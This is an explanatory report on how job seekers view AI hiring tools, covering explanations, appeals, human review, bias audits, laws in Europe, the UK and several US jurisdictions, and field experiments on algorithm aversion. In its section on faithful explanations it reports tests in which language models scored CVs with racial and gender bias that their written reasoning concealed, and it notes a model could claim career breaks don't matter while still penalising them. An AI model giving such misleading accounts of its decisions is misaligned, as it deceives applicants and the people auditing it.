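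One study asked 261 Americans how important explanations were for AI systems with accuracy between 60% and 90%. The systems made five kinds of decision, including hiring. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy, and fell only slightly as accuracy rose. People therefore seem to want explanations for more than protection against a bad system.

The researchers then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average, both a group of 112 Americans and a representative sample of 1,344 favoured accuracy. They favoured it more when the stakes were high or when something, such as jobs, was scarce, although these differences were very small in the larger sample. In an earlier study, the same conditions had led people to rate explanations as more important, so people seem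 to want both more accuracy and more explanation when a decision matters.

This conflicts less with the juries' views than it seems to. One end of the slider was an AI that was "not at all accurate", which no sensible applicant would want, while the jurors could get a partial explanation and keep expert-level accuracy. The average preference for accuracy was also modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), so a large minority probably preferred explanation. The averages also combine hiring with decisions about vaccines, hurricane rescues, insurance claims and standby flights. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy emphasised "mistakes", which may have made accuracy more attractive.

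Job seekers in the 2026 choice experiment by Wang and colleagues also valued both explanations and accuracy. An explanation raised the chance that they chose a system by about 13 percentage points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by about 28 points. These effects do not measure how much accuracy job seekers would give up for an explanation.

### Notice, criteria and reasons

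People who ask employers to be "transparent" may want any of three kinds of information, and an employer can provide one without the others.

| What the applicant learns | Example | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the employer uses AI | "Software will score your application" | Decide whether to apply, or ask for an adjustment |
| The criteria | "The skills test counts for 40 points out of 100" | Prepare, or object to an irrelevant criterion |
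| Why the employer rejected her | "You scored 55, and the pass mark was 60" | Correct a mistake, improve, or challenge the decision |

Most job seekers in the ICO's focus groups wanted to know when employers used automation and how it worked. The 2019 jurors' reasons for wanting explanations mostly required information about the individual decision. For example, an applicant can't learn from general criteria that the software misread her CV.

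One job seeker interviewed for *Let's Get You Hired* (Bhattacharya and Verbert, 2025) had been rejected three times for a manager's job. The applicant contacted the hiring manager and learned that a recruiter had seen no experience of managing people. The applicant had managed people as a senior staff engineer, but the recruiter hadn't understood that job title. Even if the published criteria had been perfectly clear, the applicant would have needed the reason for the rejection to discover the mistake.

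Organisations can also blame complexity when it isn't the real problem. Nussberger and colleagues describe a case where administrators received Covid-19 vaccines before frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula written by people. In the ICO and Turing project, some business and technology representatives who discussed the juries' results said organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, when the real obstacles were cost and staff time.

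### Do job seekers trust explanations written by AI?

Language models make written feedback easy to produce. Bhattacharya and Verbert built a system that compares a CV with a job advert, scores how well they match and explains the score. One language model plays a critical recruiter, another plays an encouraging mentor, and a third combines their views. Twenty active job seekers tried the system with their own CVs and asked it questions. Compared with their past experience of applying for jobs, they rated it 30% higher for trust and 40% higher for fairness, and found its feedback easier to act on.

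These ratings are weak evidence of how people would react to a real rejection. The system was meant to help job seekers and couldn't turn anyone down, and the job seekers were comparing it with their memories of employers who often gave no reasons.

Eighteen of the 20 participants trusted the feedback because it explained how well they matched the job, often in ways that agreed with their own view of themselves. One called some suggestions "spot-on, as I am aware of these flaws". But feedback can fit an applicant's self-image and still be wrong about why an employer rejected her. The system also sometimes missed skills in the CV. Most participants said they would forgive such errors, though they might be less forgiving if an error lost them an interview.

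How people interpret an explanation affects whether they think a decision is fair, according to research by Liao and Varshney that Lau and colleagues cite in their study of AI interviewers. A persuasive explanation could therefore make an unfair decision seem fair.

### Does the explanation give the real reason?

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects the real grounds for a decision. In the points example, the explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. When a language model gives a score and then writes a paragraph explaining it, the paragraph can be convincing and still leave out what affected the score.

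This problem has already appeared in tests of AI hiring. In 2025 tests, Karvonen and Marks found racial and gender bias in several models but no sign of it in the models' written reasoning. An applicant who read that reasoning would have seen only acceptable-sounding reasons for the decision.

Asking the software whether it is biased doesn't help much either. One of Bhattacharya and Verbert's participants asked whether a two-year career break for childbirth would affect a woman's chances. Participants thought the system was fairer when it gave neutral answers to such questions. But a model can give a lower score to a CV with a career break even if its answer is that breaks don't matter.

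Changing the CV and scoring it again is a better way to test an explanation. If the explanation for a low score is a lack of spreadsheet experience, adding that experience should raise the score. Removing a career break that wasn't part of the explanation should make no difference. An employer or auditor would need to repeat this with many CVs, because language models can give slightly different scores to the same CV. Applicants can't run the test without access to the employer's tool.

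Sometimes an applicant is rejected for reasons that have little to do with her faults. If an employer interviews the top 400 candidates, the person ranked 401st may have done everything well. A model asked to explain her rejection will probably cite some weakness, and she may needlessly spend months correcting it. Telling her that she met the standard but 400 people scored higher would be more honest and more useful.

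Human recruiters give misleading reasons too. Some participants in the ICO and Turing discussions said people tend to explain their decisions in ways that make themselves look good, and thought AI should meet a higher standard. Data scientists in the project warned against misrepresenting a decision to placate the person it affects. A false but detailed explanation can do more harm than a vague rejection letter, because the applicant is more likely to act on it.

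### Would applicants game the criteria?

Employers fear that applicants who know the criteria will manipulate the result, as one job seeker in the ICO's focus groups hoped to do. The risk depends on what the tool measures. Revealing that a tool rewards the phrase "stakeholder management" will lead many applicants to add it to their applications, but announcing a spreadsheet test will lead some people to learn spreadsheets, which is what the employer wants.

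Applicants can still game secret criteria by copying terms from the job advert into their CVs, as one graduate in the focus groups did. Secrecy also favours people with paid coaches or friends in the company, who can often find out more. Publishing the criteria gives everyone the same information, although people who are confident with technology may still make better use of it.

Very detailed feedback carries a greater risk, because an applicant who could resubmit a CV and see its exact score each time could keep editing until it passed, whether or not the changes were true. Employers can limit this by giving reasons only after a decision and checking important claims at interview. They also have to protect other people's data. Four of Bhattacharya and Verbert's participants wanted to see what successful candidates had offered, but even without names, a job title and previous employer could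 identify a recent recruit.

Employers can still publish the skills they test and how much each one counts, while keeping the questions secret, as examiners do.

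## Which safeguards matter most to applicants, and does the law provide them?

American job seekers care most about having a person make the decision. They next value a right to appeal a rejection to a human, then an explanation and the choice of human assessment from the start, and finally an independent bias audit. None of the main laws in Europe and the United States gives applicants all of these. New York City requires the audit, while European and British data protection law provides an appeal only when no human played a meaningful part in the decision.

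The evidence on applicants' priorities comes mainly from the 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues. It varied six features separately, so it can show how much each one affects people's choices. The 2019 juries could choose only between three fixed combinations of accuracy and explanation.

### Eight choices between two systems

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All lived in the United States and were looking for work, although half already had a job. Three-quarters said AI had evaluated them before.

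Each person chose eight times between two hiring systems shown side by side, picking the one they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal and an independent bias audit.

Because the features varied at random, systems with an appeal were otherwise much like systems without one. People chose 57.9% of the systems that had an appeal and 42.3% of those that didn't. The difference, 15.6 percentage points, is the effect of offering an appeal. The other effects work the same way:

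| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that people choose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Appeal | 15.6 points |
| Opt-out | 12.9 points |
| Explanation | 12.8 points |
| Bias audit | 6.8 points |

Wang and colleagues showed respondents pairs of systems. In one pair, System A's AI decided alone, wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. In System B, a human decided after AI suggestions, the error rate was 30%, and applicants got an explanation. Both systems offered an opt-out and an appeal, and neither had a bias audit.

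System A gains 28.5 points for its lower error rate. System B gains 28.7 for the human decision and 12.8 for the explanation, or 41.5 in total, which puts it 13 points ahead. People would choose each of two equally attractive systems half the time, so we'd expect them to choose B about 63% of the time. Without the explanation, the two systems would be almost tied. This calculation assumes that the effects can be added together.

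Wang and colleagues warn that the effects are not exchange rates, because each one combines how many people like a feature with how strongly they feel about it. If 60 people slightly prefer a feature and 40 hate it, its average effect can be negative even though most people like it. The effects therefore don't show that a typical applicant would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified people in return for a human decision.

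The preference for a human seems to be widespread. Among people who saw both kinds of system, 77% chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, although each person made only eight choices, too few to measure an individual's preference precisely. People who had been evaluated by AI before had much the same preference as everyone else.

The choices were also easier than real ones. The features cost nothing, nobody had to wait for an appeal, and respondents couldn't reject both systems. The survey took about five minutes, judging by the average payment and hourly rate.

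The result may overstate support for AI screening. Respondents liked it nearly as much as AI suggestions, even though the human never sees the applicants the AI rejects. They may have imagined themselves among those who pass, or just noticed the words "human decides". An employer could therefore gain much of the goodwill that comes with human involvement while software still made most of the rejections.

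### Correcting mistakes or showing respect

There are two main theories of why people value procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision is made. One, which Wang and colleagues trace to Thibaut and Walker (1975), is that a fair procedure gives people some control over the result. On this theory, applicants would want an appeal because it can correct a mistake, and they would need it less if the tool rarely made mistakes.

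The other theory is that a fair procedure shows people that the decision-maker respects them. Lind and Tyler (1988) argued for this view. An experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) supported it, finding that having a say made people think a decision fairer even when it came too late to change the result. The complaints about dignity described earlier also fit this theory, since some applicants felt slighted even when the software had shortlisted them.

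If people want an appeal only to correct mistakes, an employer could make its tool more accurate and drop the appeal without upsetting them much. But a more accurate tool won't make up for losing the appeal if people want it as a sign of respect.

Wang and colleagues tested this by checking whether each safeguard mattered more when the system made more mistakes. Appeal is the clearest case because its purpose is to reverse a rejection. Among 100 qualified applicants, appeals could reverse at most 10 wrongful rejections if the error rate is 10%, and 30 if it is 30%. If people valued appeals only for those reversals, they should value them about three times as much at the higher rate.

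Its effect was almost identical at both error rates. But a small study can miss a real difference, so the researchers decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 5 percentage points as negligible. They then checked whether the whole range of plausible values (the 90% confidence interval) fell within that limit.

| Safeguard | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | Plausible range | Within 5 points? |
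|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to +2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to +2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to +3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to +3.2 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

The result for appeal is convincing, since a rise of 2 points is tiny compared with the 30 or so that a tripling would require. The test is less informative about the bias audit, because the audit's whole effect is only 6.8 points. A rise of 3 points would be a large change, and it is consistent with the data.

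Human involvement was the exception, with an advantage of 28.5 points when the error rate was 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people wanted a human mainly to catch mistakes, the advantage should have grown with the error rate. The fall at 30% was not statistically significant in a different type of analysis, so Wang and colleagues don't conclude that people care less about human involvement when a tool makes more mistakes.

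Another comparison supports the same conclusion. By 3 points, people preferred a human who received the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applicants the AI had passed. That gap didn't widen as errors rose, even though only the human who received suggestions could advance an applicant the AI would have rejected.

These results count against the idea that people want safeguards only to correct mistakes, but they don't prove that people want them as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may have less faith in an appeal when the system makes many errors. There would be more mistakes to correct, but an appeal would seem less likely to correct them, and the two effects could cancel out. Applicants may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. General distrust of unaccountable software would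 produce the same pattern.

A simpler possibility is that respondents comparing two columns in a few seconds just counted the good features in each, without working out that an appeal is more useful when the system makes more mistakes. They clearly noticed the error rates, because they chose 64% of the systems with the lowest rate, 50% of those in the middle and 36% of those with the highest. But they could still have judged each feature separately.

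Nobody in the experiment had just lost a job opportunity, either. Wang and colleagues cite a review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) that found fair procedures matter most to people who get a bad result. Someone a tool has wrongly rejected may care much more about whether the appeal works than someone choosing between imaginary systems does. To separate the theories, researchers could tell people how often appeals succeed and ask them whether they feel respected.

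### Applicants, onlookers and borrowers

Wang and colleagues also asked whether an employer has the right to make decisions with AI, and whether respondents would apply to employers that do. Belief in the employer's right averaged 2.85 out of 5, and willingness to apply averaged 3.24. Most people's two answers were similar, but 7.8%, or about 150 people, doubted that employers had this right and still intended to apply, so receiving many applications doesn't show that applicants approve of an employer's use of AI.

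Onlookers also tend to prefer human decision-makers. Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked people to choose whether a human or an algorithm should decide somebody else's bail or bank loan. Respondents leaned towards humans even when the performance figures were equal. That preference came mainly from people who expected humans to do better in practice, while another group preferred algorithms because they expected algorithms to do better. So onlookers seem to want a human at least partly because they expect more accurate decisions.

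That may be a real difference between onlookers and applicants, but the two experiments can't establish it because they covered different decisions and features, and Wang and colleagues had no onlookers for comparison. To test this, researchers would need to show the same hiring systems to both groups.

When Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested a loan scenario, people valued explanations and the ability to contest a decision, but didn't think the process was fairer when a human supervised the algorithm. Wang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Yurrita's because their own experiment had a human make the decision, not just supervise. If so, employers won't gain much by telling applicants that staff "oversee" the software.

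Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Speed may matter even more in hiring, because an employer that reverses a rejection two months later may have already filled the job, whereas a bank can still lend the money.

### Does human review work?

A human reviewer doesn't necessarily correct the software's mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite Green (2022), who argues that people often defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check, and that rules requiring human oversight can give a false sense of security. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which letting people intervene made them more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

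But in three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. The danger for applicants is that a busy reviewer may accept any recommendation on the screen, whether it came from software or a person.

Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 30 of 100 qualified applicants and a manager checks every rejection (the figures in this example and the next are invented). If she agrees with the tool nine times out of ten when it is wrong, she reinstates three people and the error rate falls to 27%. If she reads each application before seeing the score and spots half the mistakes, she reinstates 15 and the error rate falls to 15%. The employer could describe both processes as "AI suggests, human decides".

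An appeal reaches fewer people than having a human decide from the start, because applicants have to ask for it. If 10 of the 30 appeal and half succeed, it helps five. Those who appeal may also be the most confident applicants, or the ones who know their rights, while people used to rejection may not bother.

Reviewing only appeals takes an employer much less time than reviewing every application. If 9,000 people apply and a recruiter spends five minutes on each, the work takes 750 hours. If software rejects 5,000 of them and one in ten appeals, a recruiter could spend 15 minutes on each appeal and finish in 125 hours. Many applicants already use AI to write applications, and the saving would shrink if they also used it to appeal every rejection.

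Employers can test whether their reviewers exercise any judgement by attaching low scores to some strong applications and counting how many the reviewers accept despite the scores. This is a better test than the reversal rate, because a low rate could mean either that reviewers defer to the tool or that the tool is usually right. It would probably have exposed the problem in the case the ICO described, where a manager glanced at the candidates marked red before rejecting them.

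### What the law gives applicants

The main laws differ in which safeguards they require and when applicants can use them. As of early December 2026, several of these laws had not yet taken effect.

| Law | Human assessment from the start | Human review of a rejection | Explanation | Bias audit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Limited right to refuse solely automated decisions | Yes, if solely automated | Yes, if solely automated | No | In force since 2018 |
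| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No general right | Yes, if solely automated | Yes, if solely automated | No | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act | No, but employers must oversee the tool | No | Yes, for high-risk tools | No independent audit | Main hiring rules apply from December 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Applicants can ask, but employers can refuse | No | No | Yes | Enforced since July 2023 |
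| California privacy rules | Opt-out or appeal, with an exception for many hiring tools | See previous column | Yes, on request | No | From January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Yes, where "commercially reasonable" | Yes, about the tool's role | No | From January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

The GDPR gives people a limited right not to face a solely automated decision that seriously affects them. An employer can still make such a decision in some cases, such as when the applicant explicitly consents. It must then let her state her case, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

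Employers can't always avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a credit agency, was making an automated decision when it produced a score for a lender, if the lender relied heavily on that score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose score effectively determines whom an employer rejects.

**The UK** has loosened its version of this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act lets employers make solely automated decisions more freely, although stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Employers must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention.

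Under both laws, applicants lose the right to have someone else review a rejection if a manager played a meaningful part in it. Respondents in the experiment wanted both human involvement and the right to appeal. An appeal was worth 2.5 points more to them when a human was already involved, though this difference disappeared in another analysis. Human involvement didn't make an appeal less attractive in either analysis.

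The ICO found that some employers misjudge how much their software decides, which also makes the rights hard to use. These employers won't think they have to offer an appeal, and applicants can't easily find out that they were entitled to one.

Under the EU AI Act, trained people with enough authority will have to oversee high-risk tools, including many that employers use in hiring. The Act recognises that these overseers may rely too much on the software. But Wang and colleagues distinguish this oversight from a right that an applicant can use. The overseer works for the employer, and a rejected applicant can't demand that this person reopen her case.

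The Act provides a right to an explanation of a high-risk tool's role in a decision. It already bans most uses of emotion recognition at work, which addresses one of the objections that greater accuracy wouldn't resolve.

The oversight rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says that the law doesn't class every AI system used in employment as high-risk, so some hiring tools will remain outside these rules even then.

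### An audit in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires the safeguard that applicants in the experiment valued least. Before an employer uses a covered tool, an independent auditor must compare its results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The law doesn't set a standard the tool must meet.

Employers must also tell applicants how to request an alternative process. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the city's rules don't oblige employers to provide one, so an employer can refuse an applicant's request to be assessed by a human instead of the tool.

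Suppose a hiring tool misreads a woman's CV and rejects her. An audit may show that the tool passes men and women at the same rate, but it won't explain her rejection or get anyone to review her application. An appeal could do both, though it probably wouldn't show whether the tool treats women worse in general.

Applicants ranked audits last, but that alone is not a good reason to drop them. One person's rejection is very weak evidence of bias, which usually shows up only when someone compares many applications. The survey also told respondents only whether an audit was available, not whether the tool had passed it. They might have cared more about an audit that forced employers to stop using biased tools.

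### California and its exception for hiring

California's new privacy rules come closer to what applicants want, at least as written. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that from 1 January 2027, businesses must notify people before using automated decision-making for significant decisions, including hiring. People can also ask how the system processed their information and what result it gave.

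Businesses must then offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. In the experiment, the opt-out was worth 12.9 points and the appeal 15.6, so applicants would probably be almost equally happy with either.

However, employers can often avoid offering both. The requirement doesn't apply to a tool that an employer uses solely to assess whether someone can do the job, as long as the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, describes this exception as applying to "admission, acceptance, or hiring decisions". Most employers would say their hiring tool assesses ability.

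The exception follows the error-correction theory in treating an appeal as unnecessary if the tool works and is fair. But job seekers in the experiment valued an appeal just as much when the system made fewer mistakes. The exception also lets the employer judge whether its own tool works, at least until someone challenges that judgment. An applicant can hardly do so without data on how the tool treats other people.

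Many tools fall outside the rules. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the rules cover only systems that make decisions without human involvement, and only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the tool's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

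California has given existing employees firmer protection. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) reports that from 1 July 2027, employers can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A human must check the result independently, using information from outside the system (see also Dent, 2026, *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*). Employers may still be able to reject job applicants without a human check.

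### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado has shifted from regulating tools to giving individuals rights. Its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, focused on assessing risks and preventing discrimination by algorithms. In May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which National Law Review describes as focusing on transparency, notice and recourse for individuals. That focus is closer to the order of priorities in the experiment, but the new law drops some of the checks on group bias that individuals can't carry out themselves.

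The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an employer whose tool materially influenced a rejection to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and to explain the applicant's rights, within 30 days. The applicant can ask to correct wrong personal data and can request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must look at the original evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output.

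This right is broader than its European counterparts because applicants can ask for a review even if a manager made the first decision, as long as the tool had a real influence on it.

A rejected applicant may still not learn why she failed, because the employer has to explain the tool's role but can withhold trade secrets. She can correct a wrong employment date, but the law doesn't require the employer to correct an opinion, a prediction or a score. If the software has the correct dates but wrongly predicts that she would be bad at the job, her only remedy is a human review.

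The employer must provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that receives thousands of applications could argue that it can't afford to review every rejection. Such employers are also the most likely to reject people automatically, so if many of them succeed, the right will be weaker for the applicants who most need it.

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules in November. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the rules presume that a score influenced the decision if the recruiter saw the score. An employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the recruiter had enough time, expertise and authority, and independently examined substantial other information. Evidence that the employer has sometimes gone against the software also helps. An employer that hires the top name on a ranked list without looking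 at anything else can't rebut the presumption.

These tests directly address the problem of reviewers who defer to software. They are based on what the recruiter did, rather than on a job description or a statement that "a human made the final decision". Employers will have to keep records that few recruiters keep now.

The rules also give the employer 45 days to complete a review and bar it from using AI to help. Neither provision fits well with the finding by Lyons and colleagues that rejected borrowers cared more about the speed and type of a review than about who did it. Some applicants might prefer an answer in three days from a person who used AI to find the relevant parts of the file. But a reviewer who used the same kind of software as the original screen could easily repeat its mistake.

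Businesses have objected to the cost and timing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the state had published no estimate of what compliance would cost. He asked that the final rules not apply until at least 12 months after publication. He also argued that the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" wouldn't bind it later.

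The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Staney reports that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules on that challenge. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers have 60 days to fix a violation. If an employer ignores an applicant's request for a review, she can complain to the state, but the law gives her no new right to sue.

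## Do people avoid AI hiring when a job or money is at stake?

Some people avoid AI hiring when a job or money is at stake, but far fewer than the polls suggest. In the largest field experiment, most applicants who could choose their interviewer picked an AI over a human. In several other field experiments, fewer people applied or showed interest when they learned that AI was involved. People's reactions depend a lot on the alternative and on whether a person still makes the decision.

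### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

"Algorithm aversion" means avoiding an algorithm even when it does better than a person. *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022) describes an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). Most participants relied on an algorithm's forecasts over their own when they knew nothing about its performance, but became reluctant to do so once they learned that it made mistakes. Other studies have found "algorithm appreciation", a preference for the algorithm. In research by Chugunova and colleagues (2022), over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about redistributing money.

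Neither idea fully applies to job applicants. A forecaster can see an algorithm make mistakes, but a rejected applicant rarely learns whether the rejection was a mistake. A more accurate tool also helps the employer but not every applicant. When two people compete for one job, greater accuracy makes the weaker candidate less likely to get it, so that candidate has good reason to avoid the tool.

Dargnies and her co-authors had 744 Americans solve puzzles and count zeros, then each choose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide whether to hire them or another worker. Whoever was hired earned an extra 50 pence. The managers were other participants, paid for picking the better worker. They did so 56% of the time, and the algorithm did so 67% of the time.

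In the basic version, 47% of workers chose the algorithm. With about 250 people in each version, that is too close to half to show a clear aversion. The share rose to 59% when workers knew the algorithm ignored gender, but showing them its formula didn't make them more likely to choose it. Workers who were confident in their own performance chose it more often, which makes sense if they thought it would recognise good work.

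The managers showed clearer signs of aversion. Only 34% let the algorithm decide, although doing so would have earned them more on average. Many overestimated their own judgement, and the share who let the algorithm decide rose to 50% after they received feedback on how well they had chosen.

### When people can decline to apply

Everyone in that experiment competed for the job, so it couldn't show whether AI puts people off applying. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, gave 1,191 people in the UK that option. Participants wrote a short application, then chose between a guaranteed £4 and a contest that paid £16 to the best of four applicants and nothing to the rest. Each person made this choice under four arrangements:

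| Who gave the final score | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A human alone | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A human who had seen ChatGPT's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| ChatGPT, after seeing a human's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| ChatGPT alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

When ChatGPT replaced the human entirely, about one in seven women and about one in ten men who would otherwise have applied dropped out. Having a human give the final score prevented most of the loss, and the small declines that remained could be due to chance.

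A one-in-four chance of £16 is worth £4 on average, the same amount people got for staying out. Even a mild dislike of AI could therefore change their decision. A real job is usually worth much more than the effort of applying, so the same dislike might deter fewer people.

The drop came mainly from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. They included women whose applications ChatGPT rated higher than any other group's, so some people who avoided the AI would have done well under it.

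### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European businesses. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI that talked with applicants by phone, or a choice between the two. The AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision.

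Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Those assigned to the AI also did slightly better than those assigned to a human:

| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.6% | 5.4% |

A 2026 revision of the paper adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

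Applicants accepted offers at similar rates after AI and human interviews and were about equally willing to recommend the company. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but fewer reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%) than after a human one (6.0%). These discrimination figures are uncertain because only 14% of those invited answered the survey, and the 6.0% represents just 22 people. In 5% of the AI group's interviews, the applicant ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and in another 7% the system failed.

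The 78% figure measures willingness to let AI ask the questions; a human judged the answers either way. Most opposition in polls and choice experiments is to AI making the decision, which this experiment didn't test.

The setting also matters. These were entry-level jobs paying roughly $280 to $435 a month, in a country where the minimum wage was $125 to $260. Staff turnover in the industry is very high. The interviews lasted 10 to 20 minutes and followed a fixed guide. An applicant for a senior post would lose more by talking to an AI, because they want to find out what a future boss is like. Jabarian cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best for now. He took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company after the study ended.

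The way the company offered the choice may have raised the figure. Remote applicants who didn't choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Of all the remote applicants who made a choice, 82% chose the AI. At the company's walk-in centres, where human recruiters asked, 69% did. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a large majority chose the AI even when a recruiter asked them in person.

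### Who drops out of real applications

Results have been less favourable to AI in field experiments where it replaced a human and people had no choice between the two. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, 4,562 job seekers could join a service that matched them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower when they were told that AI did the matching than when they were told a human did it or were told nothing. One likely reason is that they expected AI to bring in more competitors. In *No Thanks, Dear AI!* (2023), a public employer approached 2,000 candidates, who were less interested in an offer when the employer disclosed its use of AI. People at such an early stage have invested little and lose almost nothing by walking away.

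Later in the process, the format of the interview seems to matter more than who scores it. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They asked some applicants only to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Of those invited to a live Zoom interview, 68% took part. Of those asked to record answers to preset questions without an interviewer, only 40% finished.

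Some of the people asked to record an interview were told that AI would evaluate it, and others that the hiring team would. Completion was three percentage points lower with AI, which could be due to chance. Most of the people who dropped out were therefore avoiding the recorded interview, regardless of who would evaluate it. They included strong candidates, since 41% of college graduates completed the recording, compared with 87% of graduates who only had to click a link. A separate survey of 606 people suggested that applicants saw recorded interviews as less fair and expected more rivals to receive the same invitation.

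This helps to explain a high dropout rate in the research on the micro1 platform. In one of their two experiments, Aka and colleagues invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, and 1,108 (26%) completed it. The experiment had no comparison group with a human interviewer, so we can't tell how many applicants dropped out because of the AI. Many may have been unwilling to spend half an hour on a job they had little chance of getting.

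AI can also attract people who expect unfair treatment from humans. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web developer job in the male-dominated technology sector and told applicants at random that either AI or a hiring team would assess them. When told it would be AI, women were more likely to complete the application and men less likely, which narrowed the gap in completion rates by 36%. The total number and quality of completed applications didn't fall. Surveys suggested that women expected less bias from AI.

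Irlenbusch and colleagues instead found that AI put off women slightly more than men. Their participants competed over a short arithmetic task, and telling evaluators an applicant's gender made no difference to who applied. Women may welcome AI mainly in fields where they expect men to judge them harshly. That would fit the earlier experiments by Pethig and Kroenung, in which women chose an algorithm more often when the human alternative was a man.

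### Does experience change people's minds?

If people dislike AI decisions only because they aren't used to them, working under an algorithm should make them more accepting. A field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, tested a version of this idea with more than 1,500 American workers in 2023. The researchers first asked the workers about using algorithms instead of officials for public policy decisions, such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. A few days later, they told each worker that either an algorithm or a named staff member had assigned them to a task. Some got the task they wanted, which paid $3, and others got one that paid $1, although both tasks actually involved the same work.

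Several days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers about public policy again. The experiment found no evidence that having an algorithm as a boss changed their support for such uses of AI, whether it gave them the good task or the bad one. Reading experts' favourable comments about AI did increase support.

People the algorithm had assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort than those a human had assigned. They may not have connected a small online job with decisions about parole. The experiment doesn't show whether experience changes views about hiring in particular, and one short task is a weak test of what years of automated rejections might do.

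### Why actions and answers differ

Two-thirds of Americans told Pew that they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI in hiring decisions, yet most of the Filipino applicants who had a choice chose an AI interviewer. These results come from different countries and concern different uses of AI, so they don't prove that the same people act against their stated views. A survey within the Philippine experiment gives more direct evidence. Among applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% still chose the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected a good effect. General attitudes seem to influence the choice only modestly.

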